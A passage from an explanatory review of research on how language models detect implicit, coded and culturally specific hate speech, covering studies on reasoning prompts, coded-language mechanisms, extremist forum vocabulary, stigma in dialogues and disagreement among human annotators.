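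Asking Llama to reason sometimes turned a correct classification into a wrong one. One Italian comment calls a woman an anorexic liar. Llama's reasoning was that anorexia affects both men and women, so it classified the comment as not misogynous. The researchers found this kind of reasoning repeatedly when they read messages that Llama had misclassified only after being asked to reason.

A newer model gives better verdicts on the same Italian comments, but its explanations are still weak. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B flagged up to 89% of them when it was also given the headline each comment answered. Two of the researchers then graded explanations for 100 comments from 0 to 2, without knowing which system had written them. A 2 meant the explanation identified the implied assumption and had clear support, and the average was 0.59.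 In English, where many of the messages contain slurs or follow a stock joke format, the model flagged 97% and its explanations averaged 1.35.

So the model can label implicit misogyny correctly without understanding what the comment implies. It may be treating any negative remark about a woman as misogynous, and a test without harmless comments can't rule that out. *The "r" in "woman" stands for rights* (2025), a test of nine language models, also concludes that they rely mostly on associations between words when they judge implicit misogyny. If that is right, the two explanations describe the same failure, in which the model relies on cues because it hasn't inferred what the comment implies.

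### Does step-by-step reasoning close the gap?

In Su and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-20B, which often reasons before it answers, detected less of every kind of soft hate than Gemma 3 4B, a model about a fifth of its size. If models miss soft hate because they fail to make an inference, reasoning first should help. They take this result as a sign that generic step-by-step reasoning is not enough.

The comparison is weak evidence about reasoning because the two models come from different companies and differ in size, training data and safety training. Gemma also flagged more of the overt hate, so it may be more likely to flag any text. Isolating the effect of reasoning requires testing the same model with reasoning on and off.

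Ye and colleagues did so on REACT. The table shows the percentage of hateful texts each model found when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | With profanity, direct answer | Without profanity, direct answer | With profanity, after reasoning | Without profanity, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 57 | 89 | 69 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80 | 64 | 85 | 65 |
| Qwen3 14B | 90 | 74 | 87 | 68 |
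| Gemma 3 12B | 96 | 77 | 73 | 53 |

With reasoning, all four models still had a gap of 19 or 20 points. Reasoning raised Llama's recall on hate without profanity by 12 points, but it also raised Llama's false alarm rate on harmless profane texts from 8% to 17%. It lowered Gemma's recall on hate without profanity by 24 points. When the prompt included worked examples, reasoning made all four models 8 to 16 points worse at finding hate without profanity.

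The instructions may be part of the reason. The models were told to check first for profanity or offensive language, then decide whether the text was hateful, and to explain their answer in two or three short sentences. They were not told to consider what the text implied. The prompt therefore directed them to offensive words, the cue they supposedly rely on too much.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark of moderation under explicit rules, compared two models with their built-in thinking mode on and off. Thinking lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's macro-F1 from 0.57 to 0.47, and GLM-4.5 also got worse. The researchers suspect that the models strayed from the rules as written. That would matter less for subtle offence, which the literal words of a text often don't reveal.

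A survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), takes the opposite view, citing earlier work in which reasoning significantly improved results on nuanced abuse. In its example, the model works out which group "one of those people" refers to and what the phrase implies about them. This task differs from checking for profanity, which could explain some of the disagreement. In none of these comparisons was one of the strongest models of 2026 tested both with and without reasoning, so the question remains open for those models.

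### What a hundred missed tweets had in common

"Failed inference" covers several different problems. ElSherief and colleagues made an early list of them in 2021 by reading 100 hateful tweets that their best BERT classifier had labelled harmless.

| What made the tweet hard | Share of misses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How it frames a person or group | 25% | A headline that identifies three convicts only by their religion |
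| An implied link between statements | 19% | "I like him and he's [group]", where "and" suggests a reason |
| Colloquial or idiomatic phrasing | 17% | A remark that some kind of work is one group's "game" |
| Coded symbols | 15% | A hashtag that abbreviates a supremacist slogan |
| Irony | 15% | A mock offer to children to help replace a group |
| Common sense about social norms | 11% | A claim that [group] need "us" and not the reverse |
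| Metaphor | 7% | An animal term for people of mixed ancestry |

The shares add up to 109%, so some tweets must have had more than one difficulty. Su and colleagues' scheme of premise and rule fits some of these cases well. The remark about who needs whom, for example, is demeaning only if the reader adds the rule that people who depend on others are inferior to those who provide for them. The scheme is less useful for irony, where the reader has to reject the literal meaning before drawing any conclusion.

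The inventory shows what the missed tweets contained, but measuring how much harder each feature made them to detect would require the same count for the tweets that BERT caught. For instance, irony appears in 15% of the misses, but the researchers also classed nearly 13% of the implicit hate in their published corpus as irony, so ironic tweets may not have been especially hard for BERT to detect.

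Muti and colleagues sorted the errors of their 2024 models in a similar way. The largest category in both languages was "wrong inference", with 42 cases in Italian and 34 in English, but it also included errors with no evident cause. Missed sarcasm accounted for 26 errors in English, where the data contain many jokes, and two in Italian. Another 17 Italian errors, but no English ones, came from failing to recognise a person mentioned in the comment. In one, the writer says that a certain Pozzi was better than the woman in the news, because Pozzi did the same job but didn't sing. The model's explanation was that Pozzi was the better singer. Moana Pozzi was a famous porn actress, and a model without this information can't find the insult through reasoning alone.

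## What must a model know about codes, cultures and situations?

Besides not knowing who Moana Pozzi was, a model may not know a code's second meaning, why people in a culture find a remark demeaning, or the situation in which somebody made it. But tests of such knowledge repeatedly show that a model often has the fact and doesn't use it.

### Second meanings

*Beyond Surface Forms* tests whether models notice that a post is coded. The researchers gathered 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts in English between October 2025 and May 2026, partly by searching for likely codes and partly at random. Two annotators marked every coded expression and found at least one in 44.8% of the posts. They sorted the expressions into 11 mechanisms by how a reader gets from the written form to the meaning. Their definition of a code is broader than usual, since it includes euphemisms that nearly everyone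 knows.

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 judged each post and picked out the coded words. One prompt gave them four worked examples, and another added a description of the 11 mechanisms. For each kind of code, the table shows the percentage of posts that GPT-5.4 recognised as coded.

| Mechanism | Example | Posts | Examples only | Mechanisms described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji and symbols | An emoji for cannabis | 72 | 83.3 | 93.1 |
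| Altered spelling | "w33d" for "weed" | 151 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Metaphor or association | "Snow" for cocaine | 45 | 73.3 | 93.3 |
| Roundabout or vague wording | "Passed away" for "died" | 135 | 65.2 | 76.3 |
| Similar sound | "Not see" for "Nazi" | 331 | 64.7 | 76.4 |
| Nickname for a person or company | "The bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos | 29 | 62.1 | 100.0 |
| Initials and shortened words | "DV" for "domestic violence" | 240 | 59.2 | 72.1 |
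| Ciphers and similar rules | "161" for AFA (Anti-Fascist Action), by position in the alphabet | 63 | 58.7 | 95.2 |
| Ordinary word or number with a new meaning | "Accountant" for "sex worker" | 128 | 56.2 | 71.1 |
| Newly formed word | "Covidiot" | 56 | 51.8 | 82.1 |
| Another language or script | "Muerte" for "death" | 10 | 40.0 | 80.0 |

Without the descriptions, GPT-5.4 did best on codes that look odd on the page, such as emoji and altered spellings. It recognised only 56% of the posts that used an ordinary word or number, spelled normally, with a new meaning. The differences between rows are approximate because a post with several codes counts in several rows, even if the model spotted only one of them.

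Describing the mechanisms to GPT-5.4 raised its overall recall from 60% to 77% and lowered its precision from 87.9% to 86.3%. The model found about 150 more coded posts and raised about 36 more false alarms. Precision fell more when the model had to identify the exact words, from 79% to 71%, while recall rose from 48% to 62%.

The other two models gained less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall on posts rose from 72% to 80%, but its precision fell four points. DeepSeek V4's recall rose from 67% to 73% with no loss of precision. A longer prompt isn't enough by itself, because two of the four older lists of mechanisms that the researchers tried made all three models less accurate than the examples alone.

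The descriptions seem to help most where a rule connects the code to its meaning. Recall on ciphers rose by 36 points, while initials and ordinary words with new meanings ended up with the lowest recall in the table. A model can work out that 161 stands for AFA by matching numbers to letters of the alphabet, but it can learn that "accountant" means "sex worker" only by being told or by seeing the word used that way.

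Some of the gain is probably unrelated to decoding. GPT-5.4 surely knew what "passed away" means, and may have learned from the description only that euphemisms count. The researchers also acknowledge that a prompt listing the 11 mechanisms has an advantage, because the annotators used the same mechanisms to label the expressions.

A more basic limit is that the test doesn't measure whether a model can tell offensive codes from inoffensive ones. Many of the codes refer to drugs, sex or death, which people disguise because they expect the platform to hide posts about them. Vulnerable people also use codes to protect themselves, and the same kind of code can convey a slur or a plea for help. A model with a perfect score here would still have to work out what each code means, whom it concerns and whether it demeans them.

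### The vocabulary of extremist forums

*IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested the decoding itself on words from two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. The researchers collected 19.4 million posts and picked 3,050 candidate words from each forum based on usage patterns. Experts on the groups' rhetoric confirmed 399 of the Stormfront words and 1,401 of the Incels words as in-group language.

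Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, then defined 300 terms from each forum. With a prompt that only defined in-group language, it got 44.7% of the Incels terms right. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term, it got 90.3% right. On Stormfront terms it reached 73.5% with ten posts, though a single post was enough for most of that improvement.

De Kock and colleagues suggest that Stormfront's vocabulary is harder because it relies more on acronyms and symbols. For a post containing an acronym of a Ku Klux Klan motto about loyalty, Llama gave a made-up motto that fitted the letters. Incels users more often build new words from familiar pieces, so a few examples reveal the pattern. Context can also mislead. One term refers to a meme that mocks transgender people, but all ten sample posts used it for actual helicopters.

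In-group language isn't necessarily hateful either. One Incels post recommends exercise for better looks and health, using three words an outsider wouldn't recognise. The experts had confirmed a word as in-group language if seeing it in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the writer belonged to the group. These words are therefore evidence of membership, and a moderator who treated them as evidence of hostility would remove harmless posts like this one.

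It isn't clear why models lack this vocabulary. De Kock and colleagues point out that developers commonly remove toxic text from training data, which may give models little chance to learn these terms. Consistent with this, a smaller classifier improved by up to five points of macro-F1 at grading how radical a text is after further training on the forum posts. But the test texts were mainly jihadist and far-right, and training on the Incels forum also helped, so the classifier must have learned something besides the meanings of particular words.

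### What a culture hears as demeaning

Some remarks contain no coded language but offend only readers who know the culture. De Wynter, Watts and colleagues published an early test of this across many languages in *RTP-LX* (2025), having run their models in May 2024. They had native speakers adapt about 1,000 English prompts into 27 other languages and dialects, replacing American references where a local equivalent existed. For most languages, they also added 50 to 100 prompts about local sensitivities, which contain no profanity and are hard to translate into English. In Thailand, for instance, where criticizing the royal family can bring legal trouble, even a plain question about what a monarch does can lead to an answer that some readers find offensive.

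Annotators graded every prompt for several kinds of harm. The researchers measured each model's agreement with them using weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. The annotators' average agreement with each other was 0.62. GPT-4 Turbo came closest, at 0.22 lower on average. The models matched people fairly well on insults, violence and sexual content, but none did well on microaggressions. They tended to grade text as either harmless or extreme and skip the middle grade, where microaggressions usually belong.

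All the models agreed with people less in languages that have less text online, by up to about 10%. That figure combines every kind of harm, so it doesn't show whether agreement falls more for microaggressions than for insults in those languages.

*Beyond Surface Forms* provides newer evidence from 800 Chinese reviews on Google Maps. It used the same prompts and did not adapt the list of mechanisms to Chinese. The table compares each model's recall in the two languages. The Chinese figures are approximations calculated from the published averages.

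| Model | English, examples only | English, mechanisms described | Chinese, examples only | Chinese, mechanisms described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 77 | 17 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 80 | 54 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 67 | 73 | 11 | 26 |

GPT-5.4's score of 17% on coded Chinese reviews is probably due more to a prompt that didn't explain what to look for than to poor knowledge of Chinese. The same may be true of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model that scored even lower. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026), which supplied the reviews, tested GPT-5-mini, a weaker model, on its full collection of 7,744. The prompt defined coded language and gave examples of the kinds found in Chinese reviews, and GPT-5-mini found 80% of the coded reviews, with a precision of 69%. The examples may have given some answers away, because the whole collection contains only 184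 different coded expressions.

These reviews don't test whether a model recognises offence. Most of the codes are puns on sound. The phrase in the paper's title, "newspaper eat", sounds like the Chinese for "doesn't taste good" spoken quickly. Another reviewer writes "fried chicken" to mean "super". Codes are also rare in ordinary reviews. Wan and colleagues found them in 19 of the 5,391 Chinese-language restaurant reviews they read.

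*Lost in Translation*, a July 2026 report by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found that four chatbots were less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English. Researchers put eight questions about the war in Iran to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. They asked each question ten times in each language, which comes to 640 answers, although the report gives a total of 800.

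One question put to Gemini in English and Persian was whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". Persian has an everyday adjective like this, which implies bad character by comparison with Jews. Gemini consistently called the term antisemitic in English, but in Persian it usually discussed national interests and military strategy instead. ADL suggests that the model's training data contains far more uses of the adjective than objections to it, because much less text explains and rejects antisemitism in Persian than in English.

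On that account the model has the knowledge, since it can explain the problem in English. In one Persian answer it even mentions that people often use the phrase for negative moral traits, but it then analyses geopolitics instead of treating this as a reason to object.

ADL's evidence is qualitative and concerns how chatbots answer loaded questions, so it gives no detection rate. Its researchers used a Western account of antisemitism and read most of the Persian answers in machine translation, though a native speaker checked a sample of 20. A direct test would ask the same models, in both languages, whether the questions are offensive. GPT-5.2's lower recall on Arabic jokes than on English ones is consistent with ADL's evidence, but the jokes differed between the two languages.

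### Who says it, to whom, and after what

"Did you get this job because you're pregnant?" is an accusation when a manager asks it, but it could be a joke at the manager's expense between two pregnant colleagues who have both heard the insinuation before. *COBRA Frames* (2023) breaks such context down into a short description of the situation and the identities of the speaker and listener. Most of the tests described so far give the model only the sentence, so it has to assume a speaker.

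Supplying the identities doesn't guarantee that a model will use them sensibly. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, told five models that one person had said a joke to another and asked whether the intention was benign, malicious or uncertain. They then swapped the two people and asked again. They scored each answer *V* as 1 for malicious, 0 for uncertain and −1 for benign, and averaged the change over the set of jokes *H*:

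*B*(*A*, *B*) = (1/|*H*|) Σ [*V*(*A* → *B*) − *V*(*B* → *A*)]

The result is 0 if swapping makes no difference on average, and positive if the model rates the jokes as more malicious when *A* tells them than when *B* does. On 400 jokes that don't mention anyone's identity, it ranged from 0.27 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.77 for Claude 3.5 Haiku when *A* was able-bodied and *B* disabled. A value of 0.77 would result if the swap turned 38% of the jokes from benign to malicious and didn't change the rest. When *A* was white and *B* Black, the range was 0.13 to 0.47.

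Kim and colleagues conclude that the models treat identity as a stand-in for harm, which seems right for this part of the test. The jokes weren't at any group's expense, and the models knew nothing about the speaker beyond identity. Some of the models' judgments would be easier to defend if the jokes had targeted a less powerful group, because such jokes do more damage and a listener who has heard many of them has reason to be wary. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

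Whether a remark is offensive can depend on earlier turns in the conversation as much as on the people in it. "We should keep the knives locked away" is sensible advice from the parent of a toddler, but as a reply to the news that a new flatmate has schizophrenia, it implies that the flatmate is dangerous. Measuring the earlier turn's effect requires rating the same reply twice, once alone and once with the comment it answers. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) does this with two of Anthropic's Claude models.

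*SDARE-Bench* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies stigma in whole conversations. Stigma here means remarks that lower a person's standing because of a trait or circumstance, such as an illness. The test has 1,138 single messages and 1,388 group dialogues of eight turns among four speakers, covering 93 kinds of stigma. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, along with harmless versions for comparison. The researchers ran every text through five detectors of harmful content and discarded any text that at least one detector flagged. That removed only 67 texts, so nearly all the stigma the two models wrote was worded mildly enough to get past all five.

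Eight open models then classified each text by whether it contained stigma and, if so, which stereotype, feeling towards the person and form of discrimination it expressed. The table shows their average accuracy and that of DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of them.

| Question | Average, single messages | Average, group dialogues | DeepSeek-V3.1, single messages | DeepSeek-V3.1, group dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
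| Is there stigma? | 69.1 | 74.3 | 88.6 | 98.1 |
| Which stereotype? | 52.9 | 40.9 | 62.6 | 50.1 |
| Which feeling (such as fear or pity)? | 47.6 | 33.8 | 52.2 | 41.9 |
| Which discrimination (such as avoidance)? | 51.7 | 43.1 | 61.1 | 58.4 |

The models detected stigma slightly more often in group conversations than in single messages, perhaps because eight turns contain more hints than one. But they were less able to identify what the stigma consisted of, which Fong and colleagues attribute to the complexity of group conversation.

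The drop may be smaller than it looks. The right answer to every follow-up question on a harmless text is "none", so a model that correctly sees no stigma gets them all right. The averages therefore depend on how many harmless texts each set contains. The researchers also report a stricter score, which counts follow-up answers only where the model correctly noticed stigma. The two settings are almost level on that score, at 52.1% for single messages and 51.2% for groups. But the stricter score also includes questions where the group setting had an advantage, such as whether there was stigma at all, so some of the drop may be real.

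Spotting stigma when asked is also different from noticing it unasked. Each dialogue ends with a request for advice, and in a second test the models simply answered it. A classifier trained on experts' ratings judged that 65% of DeepSeek-V3.1's replies to the group dialogues expressed stigma themselves, although the same model had correctly judged whether stigma was present in 98% of those dialogues.

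### Codes change and tests stay the same

A code stops being useful once outsiders can read it, so its users replace it. Other words change without anyone planning it. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) give the example of "gammon", a word for a type of ham, which became a political insult in Britain. They also note that some terms for Asian people became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic. A word can also become less offensive when the people it targets reclaim it.

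One study tested 20 models on 341 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. One sentence in each pair contained a word or sense that had emerged between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling". A model should classify both sentences the same way, as hateful or not. GPT-4o classified them differently in 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. Most of these new words have nothing to do with hate, so the result shows how easily an unfamiliar word changes a model's classification. It doesn't measure how many new insults a model would miss.

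In another experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues ran the models on Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset covering 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on 2017 posts to 0.60 on 2022 posts. The researchers argue that models rely on older associations and miss newer ones.

Most of GPT-4o's decline comes from hateful posts being rarer in the 2022 data. Another model in the test identified no hateful posts, and its scores imply that about half the posts from 2017 were hateful but only 29% of those from 2022. F1 falls when the class it measures becomes rarer, even if the model is just as good as before. GPT-4o's scores for 2017 correspond to a recall of about 80% and a false alarm rate of about 30%. With the same rates in 2022, its F1 would have been about 0.63, so changes in language can account for only the small remaining drop.

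The researchers also compared how the 20 models ranked on these two experiments and on four fixed tests, including HateCheck and *Latent Hatred*. If fixed tests predicted how models handle changing language, the rankings would be similar. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 reversed ones. With so few models, all of these correlations are compatible with no relationship, and several are also compatible with a modest positive one. There is therefore no sign that the fixed tests predict results on the two experiments, but the evidence is weak.

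The answers to a fixed test of coded language also become public over time. The tweets in *Latent Hatred* date from 2015 to 2017. Since then, journalists, researchers and groups such as ADL have published explanations of many codes from that period, and the training data of a model trained in 2026 probably includes some of them. The model could recognise every code in the corpus and still miss the ones that replaced them, so a rising score on old codes is weak evidence of progress on new ones.

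The mechanisms behind coded expressions should stay useful longer than word lists. Of the 1,737 coded expressions in *Beyond Surface Forms*, 257 combine two or more mechanisms, which suggests that some new codes recombine old mechanisms. A prompt that describes the mechanisms might then help with codes nobody has listed yet. The paper doesn't test this over time, which it says would require samples from separate periods. As with the paper's English posts, the prompt would probably be weakest when an ordinary word takes on a new meaning by convention and only insiders' use of the word reveals that meaning.

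## When is a model's error really a disagreement between people?

A test counts a model as wrong whenever its answer differs from the gold label. That is reasonable for "You're an idiot", but careful readers will disagree about a polite text on banning a religious garment. The label for such a text depends on which readers the researchers asked and what they told those readers to look for. In some apparent misses, therefore, the model's answer may match that of a minority of readers, or the label may be wrong.

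### How a vote becomes a gold label

Sap, Gabriel and colleagues collected the 44,671 posts in *Social Bias Frames* (2019), from which Dönmez and colleagues later drew their test of GPT-4. Three crowd workers in the United States or Canada judged whether each post could be considered "offensive to anyone", answering yes, maybe or no.

Pairs of workers gave the same answer 76% of the time. If we treat the answers as yes or no, three workers either all agree, so all three pairs match, or split two to one, so only one pair matches. Pairwise agreement of 76% then means that the workers were unanimous on about 64% of the posts and split on about 36%.

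A majority vote gives both kinds of post the same label and hides who dissented. Dönmez and colleagues also left out the posts labelled "maybe offensive" because they considered them very subjective, so their scores describe the clearer cases.

GPT-4 seems to have agreed with the majority about as often as the individual workers did. It matched the majority on about 86% of the posts in the general hate speech set. By the same arithmetic, the average worker matched it on roughly 88%, which is all of the unanimous posts and two thirds of the split ones. The comparison favours the workers, because each one's own vote counts towards the majority, but it also favours GPT-4, which didn't have to judge the "maybe" posts.

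### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, because people would then often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa, for more than two, correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often annotators would agree if they answered at random but gave each answer as often as they really do. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, by comparing observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with missing answers and graded scales too. All three statistics are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

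Workers in the study by Sap and colleagues called posts offensive 44.8% of the time, so two workers answering at random at that rate would agree about 51% of the time. The workers actually agreed 76% of the time, about halfway from 51% to 100%, which is what the published alpha of 0.51 means. The table shows why correcting for chance agreement matters.

| Question about the post | Answered yes | Pairs that agreed | Alpha |
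|---|---|---|---|
| Is it offensive? | 44.8% | 76% | 0.51 |
| Did the writer mean to offend? | 43.4% | 75% | 0.46 |
| Does it target a group, not just a person? | 50.9% | 74% | 0.48 |
| Is it lewd? | 7.9% | 94% | 0.62 |
| Might the writer belong to the group? | 4.6% | 94% | 0.17 |

Workers agreed 94% of the time on each of the last two questions, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is far lower for the question about the writer's group. So few workers answered yes to that question that random answers with the same share of yeses would have matched more than 90% of the time.

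An alpha of 0.51 is not unusually low for this field. Sap and colleagues' average alpha across all their questions was 0.45, which they contrast with 0.22 in an earlier study of German hate speech. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, cites the same German study as evidence that agreement is often low even when annotators have detailed guidelines. Soft hate has two features that, according to the TikTok study, make labelling harder: annotators must separate hostility to a group from criticism of a policy, and the bias is only implied.

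### Missed allusions and different thresholds

Annotators of *ParsHate*, the Persian dataset, had more trouble with implicit hate than with explicit hate. Three native speakers labelled all 10,000 tweets, and their votes did not settle the label for about 16% of the implicitly hateful tweets and 6% of the explicitly hateful ones. The annotators resolved these cases by discussing them and consulting the guidelines.

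Annotators disagreed about cultural and historical references, where kappa was only 0.43, mainly because some recognised the allusion and others didn't. With sarcasm and figurative language, where kappa was 0.55, they disagreed about whether a remark was hateful or merely critical.

Only the dispute about sarcasm excuses a model's error. An annotator who misses an allusion lacks a fact and might change their vote after learning it. A model that misses the same allusion is making the same mistake, even if many people make it too.

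Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for differences in threshold in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three workers had labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. When they disagreed over "hateful" or "offensive", 58% of the pairs with different labels had more than half of their highlighted words in common. They had apparently noticed the same thing and judged it differently. This may not hold for subtle offence, because two people will easily highlight the same word if a post contains one obvious slur.

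Many of these disputes would disappear if workers were asked only whether a post is offensive. In the test set, 405 of the 950 disputed posts had only "hateful" and "offensive" votes. In the other 545, more than a quarter of the whole test set, at least one worker saw nothing wrong with a post that another worker called offensive or hateful.

Muhumuza and colleagues also trained BERT on the majority labels. It classified 80% of the unanimous posts correctly but only 58% of the disputed ones. Some of that drop may reflect disagreement between people rather than a failure of the model, because a worker chosen at random could match the majority on at most two thirds of the disputed posts. More worryingly, BERT's average confidence was still 71% when it got the hateful-or-offensive cases wrong. Its training labels did not show that people disagreed about such posts.

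### Competing definitions

People can also disagree because they are answering different questions. Sharshar and colleagues told their annotators to label a joke harmful if it contained any theme that could cause discomfort, but in their main text they define a joke as harmful only if it uses such a theme to demean or target a person. GPT-5.2 passed the pun about genitals as harmless, which is an error under the annotators' guideline but correct under the main text's definition.

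The annotators' high agreement on harm (a kappa of 0.87) doesn't show which version is better. People probably agree more easily on whether a joke mentions sex than on whether it demeans someone, so a broad rule can produce consistent labels that many readers would reject.

According to *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024), researchers in computing, law and social science have widely discussed why a universally accepted definition of hate speech isn't feasible, and cultural diversity is one reason. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) identified 14 building blocks in 20 definitions. Nearly all the definitions mention a target and some kind of problematic content, but only some mention that hate can be implicit, list exceptions or describe possible consequences.

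They then put different combinations of these blocks into the prompts of three small models, with mixed results:

- Llama 3 8B had a macro-F1 of 0.85 on HateCheck with no definition and 0.77 with HateCheck's own definition. The researchers suspect that it had seen the test during training.
- Mistral 7B improved from 0.56 to 0.62 on a set of deliberately difficult posts when the definition listed group characteristics, possible consequences and forms of implicit hate.
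- Flan-T5-XL improved from 0.72 to 0.76 on HateCheck when the definition said that the target may only be thought to belong to the group.

Wording alone can change a score by several points, but the direction is unpredictable. A newer or larger model may be less sensitive to wording.

A model given no definition of hate speech must apply its own notion of it. In *Which definition of hate speech*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Xiong (2026) tried to identify that notion for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. Xiong asked the models for a verdict on each text and also had them judge it against separate criteria from a published scheme for defining hate speech. Both models were accurate on the verdict and good at identifying the targeted group, but they misread the criterion of dominance and labelled almost all hostile speech as dominating. A model can therefore reach the correct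 verdict with a definition that differs from the researchers', and the difference would matter most for borderline texts.

### Who is judging

Even people with the same definition judge differently. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". They grouped the countries into eight regions and found that ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. With ratings scored from 0 to 4, the average was lowest (0.80) in Oceania and in the region that includes China, Japan and Vietnam, and highest (1.19) in the Arab countries.

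But these regional differences are small compared with the differences between individuals. Individual differences explained 39.5% of the variance in ratings, while country explained 2.9% and region 0.7%. Some of the individual variation may only reflect differences in how people use the rating scale. The study may also understate cultural differences, because all participants were fluent in English and rated only English comments.

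Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their moral values. People who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm, or about purity (avoiding physical or spiritual contamination), gave higher offensiveness ratings. The effects were small. One extra point on the five-point scale was associated with a rise in the rating of 0.14 for care and 0.05 for purity.

Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were smaller in that half but did not disappear. The definition covered profanity, rudeness and hurtful words meant to insult, so it gave little guidance on polite insinuations.

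Davani and colleagues also cite earlier work that found systematic differences between annotators with different political views. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, Pihulski and Kocoń (2025) asked models to judge 297 tweets about the 2020 US election as a far-right, moderately conservative, centrist or progressive person would. With DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, the verdicts of the simulated far-right and progressive readers were either nearly unrelated or tended to be opposed, with correlations between −0.37 and 0.01. The simulated moderate conservatives and centrists mostly agreed, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.85.

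This experiment shows that a model can change its verdict to suit a described reader, but not that real readers would judge the tweets the same way. The dataset included five human votes per tweet, but the researchers did not compare the simulated verdicts with those votes. The descriptions also gave the model hints, such as that the moderate conservative might find vulgar or conspiratorial tweets offensive even when they came from the right.

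### One standard or several?

Some researchers respond to this variation by writing a single standard and training annotators to apply it, as *ParsHate* does. A platform has to keep a post or remove it, and its users can reasonably expect similar posts to get the same treatment. Yphtach Lelkes, a communication researcher quoted in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, complains that technology companies now decide what people may say online "without any consistent standard". A written standard also lets researchers call a model's answer wrong, rather than just say that most people disagree with it.

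Other researchers want models to predict how different groups would judge a text. Their best argument is that a majority can outvote the people a text is about. The workers Sap and colleagues recruited were 82% White and 4% Black. If Sap and colleagues had assigned three of these workers at random to each post about Black people, Black workers would have been in the majority for about one post in 200.

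Muhumuza and colleagues describe two attempts to preserve information that a majority vote among annotators discards. Fleisig and colleagues (2023) recovered some of it by modelling the targeted group's ratings separately. Gordon and colleagues (2022) proposed "jury learning", which models every annotator and lets the operator choose how much weight each demographic group gets.

There are practical objections. The small effects of country and region suggest that a person's group is only a rough guide to their judgments. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, starts from the hypothesis that people in the same community will often disagree about texts containing slurs. Recruiting more annotators from targeted groups also means asking them to read abuse about themselves. Davani and colleagues warn that following a culture's values can conflict with fairness to marginalised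 people within it.

Modelling annotators individually avoids treating groups as uniform. Muhumuza and colleagues tried this by giving BERT a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaging the predictions, but accuracy on disputed posts fell from 58% to 55%. This wasn't a fair test of the idea, because averaging combines the minority views into a single verdict, a weakness the researchers acknowledge, and they scored that verdict against the majority label.

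The two approaches can be reconciled because one concerns fact and the other policy. A model can try to predict how various readers would take a text, and a platform can decide in advance whose reaction should lead to removal and publish that rule. For instance, it might remove a post if most members of the targeted group would find it demeaning.

### How much of the gap disagreement can explain

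Disagreement between annotators could account for all of GPT-4's small gap on microaggressions. Its recall dropped by eight points, or about eight of the 95 offensive posts. If a third of those 95 posts had split votes, as in the whole corpus, one changed vote per post could have reversed about 30 labels.

Disagreement between people probably explains much less of GPT-5.2's gap on Arabic jokes, where recall was 14 points lower on implicit harm. Any two annotators agreed 92% of the time on whether a joke was harmful, though that figure combines both languages and may be lower for implicit Arabic jokes. The broad definition of harm is a more likely source of doubtful labels.

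The soft hate test allows a better estimate because Su and colleagues had three trained annotators check 500 families of their texts. The annotators judged whether a reader could infer a hostile position from each soft version. The majority said yes for 85% of the plain soft texts, 76% of those that disguise the group and 64% of those that disguise the hostility. A model that always agreed with the majority would flag these same percentages, not 100%.

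GPT-5-mini flagged 70%, 49% and 50%. That is about 15, 27 and 14 points below the human majorities, compared with 30, 51 and 50 points below the original labels.

These smaller figures assume that every text GPT-5-mini flagged was one the annotators had accepted. For each rejected text it flagged instead, it must have missed one more accepted text, so the smaller figures are a minimum and the original ones are a maximum. The table also shows an intermediate case, where the model flags accepted and rejected texts at the same rate. All figures are percentages of the texts in a tier, and the maximum cannot exceed the share that the annotators accepted.

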